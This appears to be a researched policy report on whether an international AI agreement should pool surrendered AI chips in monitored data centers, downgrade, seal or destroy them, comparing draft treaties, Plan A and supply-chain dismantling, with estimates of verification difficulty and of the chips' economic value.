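# Surrendered AI chips: pooling them in internationally monitored data centers or destroying them

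## Four possible fates for a surrendered AI chip

AI chips are processors built for the large parallel calculations that train and run artificial intelligence models. Researchers who draft international limits on advanced AI mostly propose to enforce them through these chips, which are expensive, specialized and hard to make. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the measures in eight such proposals, and most of the measures involve finding chips, tracking them or monitoring what they compute. No government has signed such an agreement. Any that did would have to deal with the millions of AI chips that companies already own. Owners would have to surrender them, either by handing them over or by accepting supervision where the chips are. The signatories could then destroy the surrendered chips, or pool them in internationally monitored data centers and keep them running.

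### Training, inference and the need for thousands of chips

An AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers called weights. Training creates or changes a model. The chips repeatedly run example data through it, measure the error in the output, calculate how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjust the weights. Inference runs a finished model. The chips use the weights to answer a user's question, without changing them.

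Training an AI model and running it (inference) both consist overwhelmingly of multiplying and adding large tables of numbers, so a chip that is fast at one is normally usable for the other. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) notes in its *Summary* of verification methods that most chips that run AI can also train it. Nobody can therefore confirm by examining the hardware that an owner is keeping a promise to use chips only for inference.

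Computing work is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one multiplication or addition of decimal numbers. The size of a training run is its total FLOP, and the speed of a chip is the number of FLOP it performs each second. In July 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, estimated that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4 model, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, has a top speed of 990 trillion FLOP per second when it works with 16-bit numbers. At that speed, a single H100 would need about 16,000 years to train Grok 4, and 100,000 of them would need about 58 days if they never had to wait for one another.

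During training, each chip handles a share of the model or the data, and the chips must exchange results at every step before any of them can continue. Frontier training, meaning the training of the most capable current models, therefore depends on fast links between chips as well as on the chips themselves, while a far smaller group of chips can answer a user's question. To meet the demands of training, companies have put more and more chips in one place. The largest single data center held the equivalent of 80,000 H100s in August 2024 and 300,000 in June 2025, and Epoch AI found that the capacity of the largest data center has doubled every seven months.

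### Counting unlike chips

Surrendered chips would come from several makers and generations, so negotiators need a common unit to count them. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, the computing capacity of one H100 chip. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database, because each has about 2.3 times the computing capacity of an H100.

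Sources calculate H100-equivalents in two ways. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty with commentary, rate the H100 at 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* counts 8-bit operations instead and gives 1,979 trillion a second. Halving the length of the numbers roughly doubles a chip's speed, so for most chips the ratio to an H100 is about the same either way.

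A more serious weakness of the H100-equivalent is that it rests on speeds quoted in specifications and ignores memory and the links between chips, which matter a good deal for inference. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reported that the world's capacity to run AI agents, models that carry out long tasks in many steps, had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while plain computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Two stocks of chips with the same number of H100-equivalents can differ widely in how much useful work they do for customers.

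### The four fates

The signatories have to find the chips before they can decide what to do with them. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's tracing of 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them, which leaves 4.5 million less well accounted for. Smuggled chips are also hard to trace. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) puts the computing power smuggled into China by the end of 2025 at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents. An inspector can certify what happened to every chip on a list without knowing about chips that were never listed. This limitation applies equally to all four fates below.

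**Destruction** ends all use of the chip. Inspectors match it against the register, watch the destruction and sign a certificate. The chip then needs no further attention, but its parts might. High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory packaged with the processor, is the most expensive component of an AI chip, and in late 2025 it was perhaps the tightest limit on production. A party that shredded its processors but secretly kept the memory might hold a scarce component for new chips. Scher and colleagues would therefore forbid salvage without permission and count a broken chip as working until inspectors certify its destruction.

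**Permanent downgrade** is an irreversible change that leaves a chip useful for some work but poor at large-scale training. Engineers might cap the chip's arithmetic performance or its connections to other chips, which large training runs depend on. Inspectors would need to confirm a truly irreversible change only once, but they would still have to watch for owners gathering large numbers of downgraded chips. MIRI warns that closely monitoring large data centers gives cheaters a reason to spread a training run across many small ones.

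It is doubtful that anyone can make such a change to existing chips, since software may be able to lift a limit that software imposes. Even some chips designed for inference from the start may not be limited to it. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) judged that some of those already on sale could probably do training with some effort, though a few inflexible designs may be bad enough at it to count as inference-only. MIRI thinks a determined state might manage to train AI models even with chips that train inefficiently, and that a trustworthy inference-only chip would need a design that explicitly rules training out.

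**Sealed storage** keeps the chip intact but switched off, under inspectors' seals. The owner can't use the chip while it is sealed, but it can do everything it did before once someone breaks the seal. Inspectors must check continuously, but only that the chip is present and off. A single AI chip at full load draws around 1,000 watts, so anyone measuring the power supply could easily detect a large cluster being switched back on. Tampering is a less obvious danger. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a report on building tamper-resistant controls into chips, suggests that protected chips keep a log of when they were off and that owners explain the gaps, because a chip is easier to alter when it is powered down. Stored chips are always off, so inspectors have to rely on cameras and seals to detect tampering, instead of the log a running chip might keep.

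Storage interrupts the owner's income and also uses up the years when a chip is most competitive. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between the release of a leading chip and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. A chip sealed for those years can still perform as many operations as before, but its successors outperform it.

**Supervised use** keeps the chip running on permitted work, such as inference with existing models or small training runs. It preserves the most value but requires the most work from inspectors, who must know what the chips are computing continuously for as long as the agreement lasts. They might station staff on site, install tamper-proof cameras, measure power draw and network traffic from outside the chips, and rerun a sample of the operator's declared work. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design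 in which the operator commits to its records in advance and verifiers check a random sample. The captured evidence could show which hardware performed each pass of data through a model, and when.

Where such checks leave doubt, Koopmanschap and Barten would switch the hardware off and continuously verify that it stays off. Part of the appeal of supervised use is that it can therefore become sealed storage at short notice.

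Supervised use also assumes that existing models are safe enough to run. Scher and colleagues share that view and wrote their draft mainly to stop training. They acknowledge that a model able to cause catastrophe through inference alone, or to automate much of AI research, would require controls on inference too, which would be more invasive. The more capable the models that exist when an agreement is signed, the less reassuring it would be for an inspector to confirm that the chips are only running inference.

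### Where the chips stand, and who holds them

Consolidation means bringing surrendered chips into a small number of monitored facilities, which are declared data centers open to foreign or international inspectors. It need not involve moving many chips. Under the proposal by Scher and colleagues, a large data center could stay where it is and admit inspectors. Smaller groups of chips might have to move to a larger site, and their owners would keep using them remotely.

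The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, relies more on relocation in Plan A, its 2026 scenario of an agreement between the United States and China. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the two countries first establish where almost all existing chips are, then move them to licensed data centers that the other side's auditors may inspect. Moving chips leaves inspectors fewer sites to watch, but it takes time, requires buildings and power at the destination, and exposes the chips to theft or substitution in transit. Supervising chips where they already are avoids these problems, but inspectors must then work with the layout and location the original owner chose.

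A chip's custodian physically holds it and controls who can reach it, while its owner has legal title and, usually, the income. The AI industry already separates ownership from use on a large scale, since cloud companies own virtually all of the computing capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic rely on. A pooled chip could likewise remain a company's property and earn money for it while an international body had custody. In an emergency, custody matters more than ownership, because legal title does little for an owner who can't reach the chips.

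### Breakout and seizure

Any stock of chips that isn't destroyed is at risk of breakout and seizure. Breakout is an open or secret rush to do what the agreement forbids before others can stop it, and breakout time is the time from the start of that rush to the forbidden result. Seizure happens when a state or group takes control of a monitored facility or its chips in violation of the agreement. Either can happen without the other. A host government that already runs the building could begin a banned training run without seizing anything, and a government might seize a facility for the revenue and never attempt a banned run. In the worst case they happen together, with soldiers expelling the inspectors and engineers starting a banned run the same day.

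The four fates leave a would-be violator with different amounts of work. Supervised chips already have power, cooling and often fast links to one another. Sealed chips need unpacking and installation, unless they sit switched off in their original racks. Downgraded chips might work poorly or not at all, depending on how hard the downgrade is to reverse. If the chips are destroyed, the violator must obtain new ones. Scher and colleagues estimate that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if the agreement decommissioned both the existing chips and the supply chain that makes them. If the supply chain survived, the delay could be short.

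### One million H100-equivalents

The calculations in later sections use a reference stock of one million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's cumulative AI computing capacity above 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, so the reference stock was then less than 7 percent of the total. The share has shrunk since, as Google's TPU chips alone added about 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026. The reference stock would fill nearly one and a half data centers the size of the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, which Epoch AI put at roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents and 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity in July 2026. At the same ratio, the reference stock would need about 1.6 gigawatts.

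Megatons to Megawatts inspired the proposal to pool such a stock. Under that programme, Russia diluted weapons-grade uranium into fuel for American power stations after the Cold War. Dilution, or down-blending, allowed the uranium to generate electricity while preventing its quick return to use in bombs.

A chip in supervised use is physically unchanged, and only the people and instruments around it prevent its use in a banned training run. Scher and colleagues, who would let existing chips survive, concede that this may make breakout time too short, but they argue that strong verification and the will to enforce should be enough. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, warns that a race after the collapse of Plan A would be much faster and more dangerous than if the plan had never begun. The added danger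 is small for someone already nearly certain of catastrophe without a deal, but it could be very large for someone who puts that risk at 10 percent. The decision about any surrendered stock therefore depends on whether the value of keeping the chips justifies leaving their capability in existence.

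## What the draft agreements say about existing chips

Article V of the draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 would gather almost all of the world's AI chips into monitored facilities, without requiring anyone to destroy a working chip or give up ownership of one. Other writers propose that governments destroy the chips, and some would dismantle the chip factories too. All of these proposals begin with a search for chips, and much of the disagreement between them is about how much damage a few hidden chips could do.

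### Sixteen chips and 120 days

Article V applies to any group of AI chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, which Scher and colleagues call a covered chip cluster. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Each government would have 120 days from the start of the agreement to find every covered cluster in its territory and bring it into a declared facility. Owners of smaller groups could keep them without monitoring, as long as they didn't network them into larger ones, rotate them between sites to avoid inspectors or use them for banned training.

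The definition has to stop owners from splitting a large cluster into small ones. Three eight-chip servers in the same building therefore count as one cluster. Chips in separate buildings also count as one if the links between their machines add up to more than 25 gigabits a second, which is faster than internet connections outside data centers. An earlier version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, counted only computing capacity. The November draft added a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, the combined memory of 16 H100s, to make it harder to spread a banned training run over many small groups of chips.

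By the same 120-day deadline, each government would give a register of its clusters to the Coalition Technical Body, the agency that would coordinate inspections. The register would list where the chips are, their type and number, their serial numbers where available, and the links that connect them. Governments would update it every 90 days. They would also have to give 14 days' notice before anyone moved chips, even within one country, and wait for the agency's approval. Inspectors could watch the move. In an emergency, a government could move chips first and report it afterwards.

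Article V allows destruction only as a way to dispose of broken, defective or surplus chips. Owners could scrap a chip only under supervision and by an approved method, with a certificate sent to the agency. Without that rule, an owner could report working chips as scrap and keep them.

Scher and colleagues chose the number 16 partly to fit their limits on training. They would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, which is one five-hundredth of Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train Grok 4. For further training of models that already exist when the agreement starts, the limit would be 10²³ FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve any run above 10²² FLOP in advance. Sixteen H100s running at half their top speed on 8-bit numbers perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would reach each limit in the following times.

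| Limit | Rule above the limit | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Inspectors must approve the run | 7 days |
| 10²³ FLOP | Ban on further training of existing models | 73 days |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban on all training | 2 years |

Scher and colleagues rely on the two-year figure, which they think would make a banned run somewhat impractical on undeclared chips. The limit on existing models is much easier to break. Someone with 16 unmonitored H100s could exceed it in about ten weeks, and the weights of many capable models are already public.

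The limit would also become less effective as algorithms improved. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If the trend continued, 16 chips would do in three years what 432 can do now. Their draft agreement would therefore restrict research on better algorithms as well as training. In an urgent case, it would also let the agency's director change the 16-chip limit immediately, for up to 30 days, without approval from the member governments on its council.

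Enforcing a limit of 16 would already be difficult, and a lower limit would make the search harder. Scher and colleagues think data centers with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. Police and regulators would have to find the smaller clusters through mandatory reporting, sales records and interviews with the technicians who build data centers. That could work in a country whose government wants to find the chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a government could sabotage its own search, in which case they rely on foreign intelligence and on inspections that other members can demand.

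The 120-day deadline might also be too short for chips that have to be moved. Scher and colleagues expect governments to locate the large data centers within days or weeks, but some chips might have to wait for new data center space. They also describe a staged alternative in which governments would declare data centers with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first ten days, and those with more than 10,000 in the next 30. This would allow time to add inspectors, but it would also give cheaters more time to hide small clusters, which are already the hardest to find.

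### Why Scher and colleagues would pool the chips

Today's chips lack secure built-in controls that would let inspectors monitor them remotely. Inspectors therefore need physical access, which is practical only if the chips are at a limited number of sites. Scher and colleagues think the only other feasible option at present is to destroy the world's entire stock of AI chips.

Aarne, Fist and Withers estimated in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) that engineers would need two to five years to develop controls that could withstand covert attacks by a capable state, though less secure versions might be ready within months. Scher and colleagues saw no significant progress by late 2025, so they counted the two to five years from then. They think owners could retrofit existing chips in another one or two years if inspectors already knew where the chips were. Together, these estimates imply that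 existing chips would have to stay pooled for about three to seven years before the controls were in place. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* leaves a similar gap because its controls would go into new chips, not those already sold.

On this view, pooling would be temporary, and owners could eventually take back their retrofitted chips. But the chips might not be worth retrofitting by the time the controls were ready. Epoch AI puts the median time between a leading chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it at 3.9 years, so much of the stock would probably be past its most competitive years by then.

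If members kept the chips working instead of destroying them, they could also offer access to countries that hesitated to join. The draft agreement on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would let only members own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. A government that joined could keep running existing models, while one that refused would face export controls and possibly worse.

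Scher and colleagues also want to make the chips easier to disable. Other members can watch a few large sites more easily than many small ones, and can shut them down if the host breaks the agreement. Scher and colleagues argue that a government that expects a shutdown is less likely to attempt a breakout.

They admit that keeping the chips was a compromise between effectiveness and what governments would accept, and that they may not have found the best balance. To guard against a quick breakout, they still rely on strong verification and the will to enforce the agreement.

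This answer is confident, but it includes no calculation of how long a breakout would take or how quickly other countries could respond. It is also more convincing for small countries than for the United States or China. Most frontier AI development takes place in those two countries, and each could veto the agency's decisions under the draft. If one of them broke out, stopping it would be mostly up to the other.

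### Plan A: finding 98.5 percent of the chips

Plan A comes from *AI 2040*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction. The plan would also pool existing chips, but it calls for building many more and using them to train more capable models under supervision.

According to Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose author contributed some of the writing, the United States and China would first take joint control of the supply of new chips and then find the existing ones. Most existing chips are in data centers that use as much electricity as a power plant produces, which makes them hard to hide. The two governments would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia, which designs chips, and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of the advanced ones. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would locate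 98.5 percent of existing chips.

All of those chips would go to monitored facilities, which Plan A calls whitesites. Some would go into cold storage, the plan's version of sealed storage. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the monitoring technology would take one or two years to prepare. Companies such as Anthropic and Alibaba would keep training models and selling access to them, up to a capability limit that the two governments would raise together.

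Plan A's 98.5 percent figure looks optimistic by today's evidence. Epoch AI has traced 78 percent of AI chips to their owners, although it can't demand records as a government could. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's computing power. Even Epoch AI's lowest estimate, 290,000, is about 2 percent of the 15 million H100-equivalents in the world in January 2026, which is more than the 1.5 percent that Plan A expects to miss in total. The Chinese government may know where many of the smuggled chips are and could declare them, but the United States would still have to decide whether to believe the declaration.

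Plan A is designed to work despite some cheating. Astral Codex Ten reports that a country which hid 1.5 percent of its computing power would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage from it. The estimate depends on how much computing power everyone else has. In one branch of the scenario, a secret project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029 and uses roughly half of them for AI research, so the secret project has about one two-hundredth of the computing power of declared research. Plan A calls for progress to come mainly from additional chips because a secret project could copy a better algorithm but not a data center.

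Scher and colleagues reject this way of measuring the danger. They argue that the risk depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, in reply to critics who would monitor only new chips because these will soon outnumber old ones. Each approach suits its own agreement. Scher and colleagues would stop frontier training, so a hidden project that kept training would eventually overtake the declared ones, however few chips it had. Plan A would let the declared projects keep advancing, so a hidden project would have to catch up with them.

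Plan A would also use the chips quickly because its authors don't expect the agreement to last. Astral Codex Ten points out that the New START treaty between the United States and Russia expired in 2026, and that the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years. On this view, the signatories should use their supervised chips to work out how to make AI safe while they can. A collapse would be more dangerous under this plan than under the draft by Scher and colleagues, because far more chips could be misused. If the agreement took effect at the start of 2029, the signatories would pool a stock about 200 times the size of the reference stock.

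Both plans leave the chips privately owned. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States could consolidate them using eminent domain, its power to take private property for public use in return for compensation. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement doubted that private ownership could last, arguing that a government that believed superintelligence was coming would take over the AI companies, and that American law and past nationalizations would make that possible.

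### Destroying an agreed share of the chips

Governments could avoid most of the monitoring if they agreed to destroy chips. An inspector can easily confirm that a chip has been destroyed, but would struggle to confirm that a working chip isn't being used to advance AI. In the simplest version, the United States and China would each destroy a fixed fraction of their stock once AI reached a certain level of capability. A well-run agreement that kept the chips for safety research or ordinary business would probably be better. The case for destroying a share of them is strongest if governments can't set up such an agreement in time.

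This kind of deal still depends on an accurate count, and deeper cuts need a more accurate one. Suppose a country has one million H100-equivalents and agrees to keep half of them. If the other side fails to count 50,000 of them, the country ends up with 550,000, or 10 percent too many. If it had agreed to keep only 100,000, the same mistake would leave it with 150,000, or 50 percent too many.

Intelligence agencies might be able to count a rival's chips to within 5 percent, especially if they started while companies were still keeping normal records and had no reason to hide anything. But public estimates of Huawei's 2025 chip production, from SemiAnalysis and Bloomberg, differ by 50 percent. Each government might also distrust production records from the other side's manufacturers.

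Nuclear arms reductions offer a partial precedent. A surplus warhead has no civilian use unless someone turns its uranium into reactor fuel, but an old AI chip can still do useful work. Governments that destroyed their chips would be giving up something valuable, which makes it harder to win domestic support for the deal.

Destroying chips would also gain little time if the factories kept running. Epoch AI found that the world's computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, so if few chips were retired, about 62 percent of the stock at the end of that year was new. At that rate of production, manufacturers could replace half of the world's stock in about ten months and 90 percent in about a year and a half. Production has been growing, so the actual times would probably be shorter.

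### Dismantling the factories as well

Several writers would therefore remove the factories along with the chips. In *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain* (2026), AI safety researcher David Krueger presents this as a way to avoid both governments that watch everything people do and AI that helps terrorists build biological weapons. He argues that if the hardware were gone, governments wouldn't need to monitor how people use it.

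Krueger thinks the job is feasible because so few companies can make advanced chips. TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces, using lenses from the German company Zeiss. Governments could buy out the companies and buy back chips that inspectors had missed, perhaps for well above the market price. The buyback would give holders of smuggled chips a reason to come forward, whereas the other proposals leave finding those chips to police and intelligence agencies. Governments might also need to watch former industry workers to make sure they didn't start again in secret.

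Krueger admits that the effort would miss some chips, and that these would become more dangerous as publicly available models improved. The longer governments wait, the less effective dismantling would be. The essay also doesn't say clearly how much of the chip industry would shut down. Krueger writes that consumers would lose little except AI if chip technology went back a decade, since phones and laptops have hardly improved lately. A reader asked whether TSMC would close entirely, and whether shutting silicon mines would stop the production of other electronics. The cost of the proposal depends heavily on the answers.

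Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* disagrees with Krueger about surveillance. It compares Plan A's rules to the American regulation of Xanax, a controlled medicine, which annoys doctors and patients but applies mainly to factories and hasn't led to mass surveillance. It argues that AI chip factories should be easier to regulate because there are fewer of them and they belong to larger companies. If that is right, pooling chips wouldn't require the surveillance that Krueger wants to avoid.

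A commenter on the forum LessWrong, discussing the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, proposed that China and the American allies destroy a large share of their AI chips, the factories, the most advanced lithography machines and the equipment for making those machines. Companies would also break up their engineering teams so that the knowledge of how to work together was lost. The commenter estimated that rebuilding the industry and training frontier models again would take 10 to 20 years. Governments would therefore have time to negotiate a new agreement if the first collapsed, whereas the commenter expected a collapse of Plan A to restart the race almost immediately.

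The commenter also thinks governments can control physical objects, such as chip factories, much more easily than ideas. Plan A depends partly on regulators slowing the progress of algorithms, and the commenter imagined a way this could fail. An Indian company publishes a vague paper about a new training method that makes its model slightly smarter. An American agency with 200 staff, busy with complaints about bias and about a data center that harms fish, takes months to respond. By then, companies elsewhere have copied the method.

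### What a hidden project could do in a world without chips

A Plan A co-author replied that this proposal to dismantle the supply chain was plausibly as good as Plan A or better. The co-author described it as a variant of Plan S, a shutdown that *AI 2040* includes as an alternative and describes in less detail. Participants in the discussion describe Plan S as an attempt to gain more than 25 years.

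The author's main objection to destroying the chips was that it could put a secret project ahead. Under Plan A, a country that hid 100,000 chips would gain little, because the declared data centers would have far more. If governments had destroyed the declared chips, the same 100,000 might be the largest cluster in the world. Its owners could spend the 2030s improving their algorithms by a factor of 10 to 100. By 2040 they might be a few years from automating AI research, while the official negotiations over a restart had made no progress.

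The search for chips would therefore have to be more thorough before mass destruction than before pooling. A hidden stock of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be less than 1 percent of the world's total in January 2026. Even if searchers found the 98.5 percent hoped for in Plan A, about 225,000 H100-equivalents would remain hidden, more than twice as many as in the example.

The commenter was less worried about secret projects. The commenter argued that governments that had blown up their own chip factories would be so obviously serious that neither the United States nor China would risk being caught. Spies would have a better than 70 percent chance of discovering a secret project, and an attack would probably follow. A secret project would also have trouble turning a better model into power without large data centers or robot factories, whereas under Plan A, a smarter secret model might help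 its owners take over the many chips and robots that already existed.

The commenter also understood that most AI chips break after about five years of use, so a secret project that couldn't buy replacements would slowly run out. The project could delay this by keeping spare chips switched off until it needed them. Pooled chips would wear out too. If the reference stock broke down evenly over five years, inspectors would have to certify the destruction of about 550 H100-equivalents every day. Supervisors would eventually destroy most of the pooled chips, and the owners would need new ones to keep the facility going.

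A member of Lightcone, an organization whose staff worked on *AI 2040*, suggested a middle course between Plan A's growth and removing the industry, in which governments would severely restrict the supply of chips but let algorithms improve. This person thought the restriction alone would in many cases gain 15 to 30 years, and one of the scenario's authors counted the idea among about five plans that could compete with Plan A. Governments could then keep using their existing chips under supervision without adding a much larger stock for someone to seize.

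### The political will each plan needs

All of these proposals come from research groups and individual writers. Scher and colleagues wrote that in mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt. They therefore suggest starting with measures that build confidence and show each side more of what the other is doing, then working up to the full agreement. Astral Codex Ten says that Plan A assumes American leaders will make wise choices, and tries only to make other countries' responses to those choices believable.

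Krueger considers the United States the main obstacle to dismantling, because it is far ahead in AI and is racing hardest to build superintelligence. He notes that his proposal goes beyond the moratorium on building data centers that Senator Bernie Sanders has called for. That moratorium would leave existing chips in place.

The Plan A author who answered the LessWrong commenter thought that governments with the will to adopt Plan A might well have the will to dismantle the industry too. But pooling and destruction need that will at different times. Destruction needs most of it at the start, when governments have to pay off the owners and accept the loss, and again whenever someone tries to rebuild. Pooling is easier to start, but for as long as the agreement lasts, governments have to keep paying inspectors, admitting foreign auditors and resisting the temptation to use the chips. The more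 a government expects support to fade, the more reason it has to destroy its chips while it can instead of pooling them.

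## How much value destruction would lose: economic estimates

A government that destroys an AI chip loses the chip's sale price and the income from the computing it would have done. Both rose during 2026 because companies wanted more chips than factories could make.

### The size and price of the stock

Epoch AI estimated that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were operating. They shipped about 4.5 million in the last quarter of that year, based on figures in Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* found that the capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, chipmakers would have sold about 33 million by the middle of 2026 and more than 50 million by the end of the year.

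Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that more than 60 large sites represented 12 million H100-equivalents in July 2026, or about 27 percent of the world's deployed computing power. That implies a world total of 44 million, which is higher than the previous count but probably too high, since some of those sites were still under construction. By the end of 2026 the reference stock will be about 2 percent of the world's total.

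Scher and colleagues priced 16 H100s at $500,000 in mid-2025. At that price, the reference stock would cost $31 billion new. New H100s cost about as much a year later. Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026) lists $25,000 to $35,000 for a single card in July, and Fluence's *NVIDIA H100 Deep Dive* lists $35,000 to $40,000 for the version that data centers mostly use. An eight-chip system costs at least $400,000, or at least $50,000 per chip with the server and its other parts included. These are sellers' list prices for small orders, and large buyers probably pay less.

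Surrendered chips would be secondhand, but sales have grown so fast that about 60 percent of the stock is less than a year old, and the average age is about 1.1 years. Epoch AI calls the service life of AI hardware "a matter of controversy". If owners write chips down evenly over three years, a typical million H100-equivalents keeps 66 percent of its purchase price. With a six-year write-down, it keeps 82 percent. The reference stock would then be worth $21 billion to $26 billion.

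Multiplying by 50 gives more than $1 trillion for the world's stock, but that is an upper limit. Newer chips deliver more computing power per dollar than the H100, so a mixed stock would cost less to replace. Owners also could not raise that much by selling, because a sale of that size would collapse the price.

### What the chips earn

Most AI companies rent chips, so rental prices directly measure what the chips' work is worth. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, the price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Customers who rent without a contract pay more. Narahari (2026), in *H100 Rental Price in September 2026*, found rates from about $2 to $12 an hour and cited a market median near $3.39. Amazon charged $5.97 for capacity reserved in advance, according to the updated edition of IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices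 Compared* (2025).

At $2.35 an hour, a million H100s would bring in $20.6 billion a year. OpenAI's spending provides a check on this figure. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, which implies about $17 billion for 2025. Its capacity grew from 386,000 to 1.74 million H100-equivalents during 2025, an average of just over a million. It therefore paid about $16 billion per million H100-equivalents that year, close to the rent at late 2025 prices.

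The rent also pays for buildings, networks and electricity. Destroying the chips would leave the buildings and networks intact and save the electricity. Servers account for 60 percent of the cost of owning and running a large AI data center, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. On that basis, about $12 billion of the yearly rent pays for the chips and the servers around them.

An agreement that banned frontier training would reduce demand for AI chips. OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and research, which includes training. If other companies did the same, a ban would free up to half of the world's chips for inference, and chip rents might fall sharply at first.

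How long prices stayed low would depend on demand for tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. In Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), demand grows about 10-fold a year while the capacity to meet it grows 3.4-fold. At those rates, demand would roughly triple relative to supply each year, and the freed chips would have buyers within about eight months. But part of that growth comes from better models. If an agreement froze the models, customers might find fewer new uses for them.

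### Why uranium keeps in store and chips do not

Uranium-235, the isotope that powers reactors and bombs, has a half-life of about 700 million years. A tonne of reactor fuel yields about as much heat after 20 years in a warehouse as when new, and competitors cannot make it obsolete by selling uranium that yields more energy per atom. Its price fluctuates, but the owner can wait for a better one. This is partly why Russia could dilute its weapons uranium and sell it gradually over two decades.

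A sealed chip might outlast one that runs hot all day, but it still loses value as newer chips do the same work more cheaply. An owner with a limited power supply also has to choose between running the old chip and running a new one that does more with the same electricity.

That comparison holds only if new chips keep arriving. If an agreement also closed the factories, no newer chips would replace the old ones, and the remaining stock would grow scarcer as chips broke down. Sealed chips would then hold their value more like uranium does. Their value therefore depends less on how they are stored than on the agreement's rules for production.

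### Falling inference costs and old chips

The price of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year, according to a September 2026 article from Epoch AI. Estimates vary widely by test, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites annual declines from about 3-fold on one mathematics benchmark to as much as 1,000-fold for some levels of performance.

Whether this helps or harms the owner of an old chip depends on where the savings come from. If they come entirely from better software and smaller models, the same million H100s could answer 13 times as many questions at one-thirteenth of the price, and the owner's income would stay the same if customers bought all the extra answers. If they come entirely from better chips, the old chips would answer the same number of questions at one-thirteenth of the price, and the owner would lose 92 percent of the income.

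Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* compares the growth of inference capacity with that of plain computing capacity, which suggests how much of the fall in prices came from new hardware. Per H100-equivalent, the world's chips became about 1.8 times better at running agents in a single year, a gain that owners of old chips can't share. Most of the remaining sevenfold fall probably came from software and smaller models, which also run on old chips, although some of it may come from sellers accepting thinner profits.

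Old chips can do useful work for longer as costs fall, but better hardware makes them unprofitable sooner. If H100 rents fell 1.8-fold a year from $2.35 an hour, they would take about four and a half years to reach 16 cents, roughly the hourly cost of running the chip in a large data center. That is somewhat longer than the 3.9 years for which leading chips typically train frontier models. Rents could fall faster, since newer chips also offer more raw computing power per dollar.

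An agreement could slow both effects. Under the draft's restrictions on algorithm research, pooled chips would miss much of the software gain.

Chips do not always lose value this steadily over short periods, as the 2026 rental market shows. Tunguz, a venture investor, found that the gap in hourly rent between Nvidia's B200 and its older H200 shrank to 28 cents in November 2025, when supply was plentiful, and had widened to $1.80 by the second quarter of 2026. He sees the wider gap as a sign that older chips lose value when new AI models need newer designs. But rent for the even older H100 also rose over the winter.

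### What a downgraded chip could still earn

A permanent downgrade would keep part of the chips' income, if engineers could find one that owners couldn't reverse. The amount depends on which ability they remove. Epoch AI's study of inference models one rack of 72 linked Nvidia chips running Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model, for users who each send 8,000 tokens and receive 1,000. Reading the users' text mostly takes arithmetic, while writing the answers mostly takes moving data from memory.

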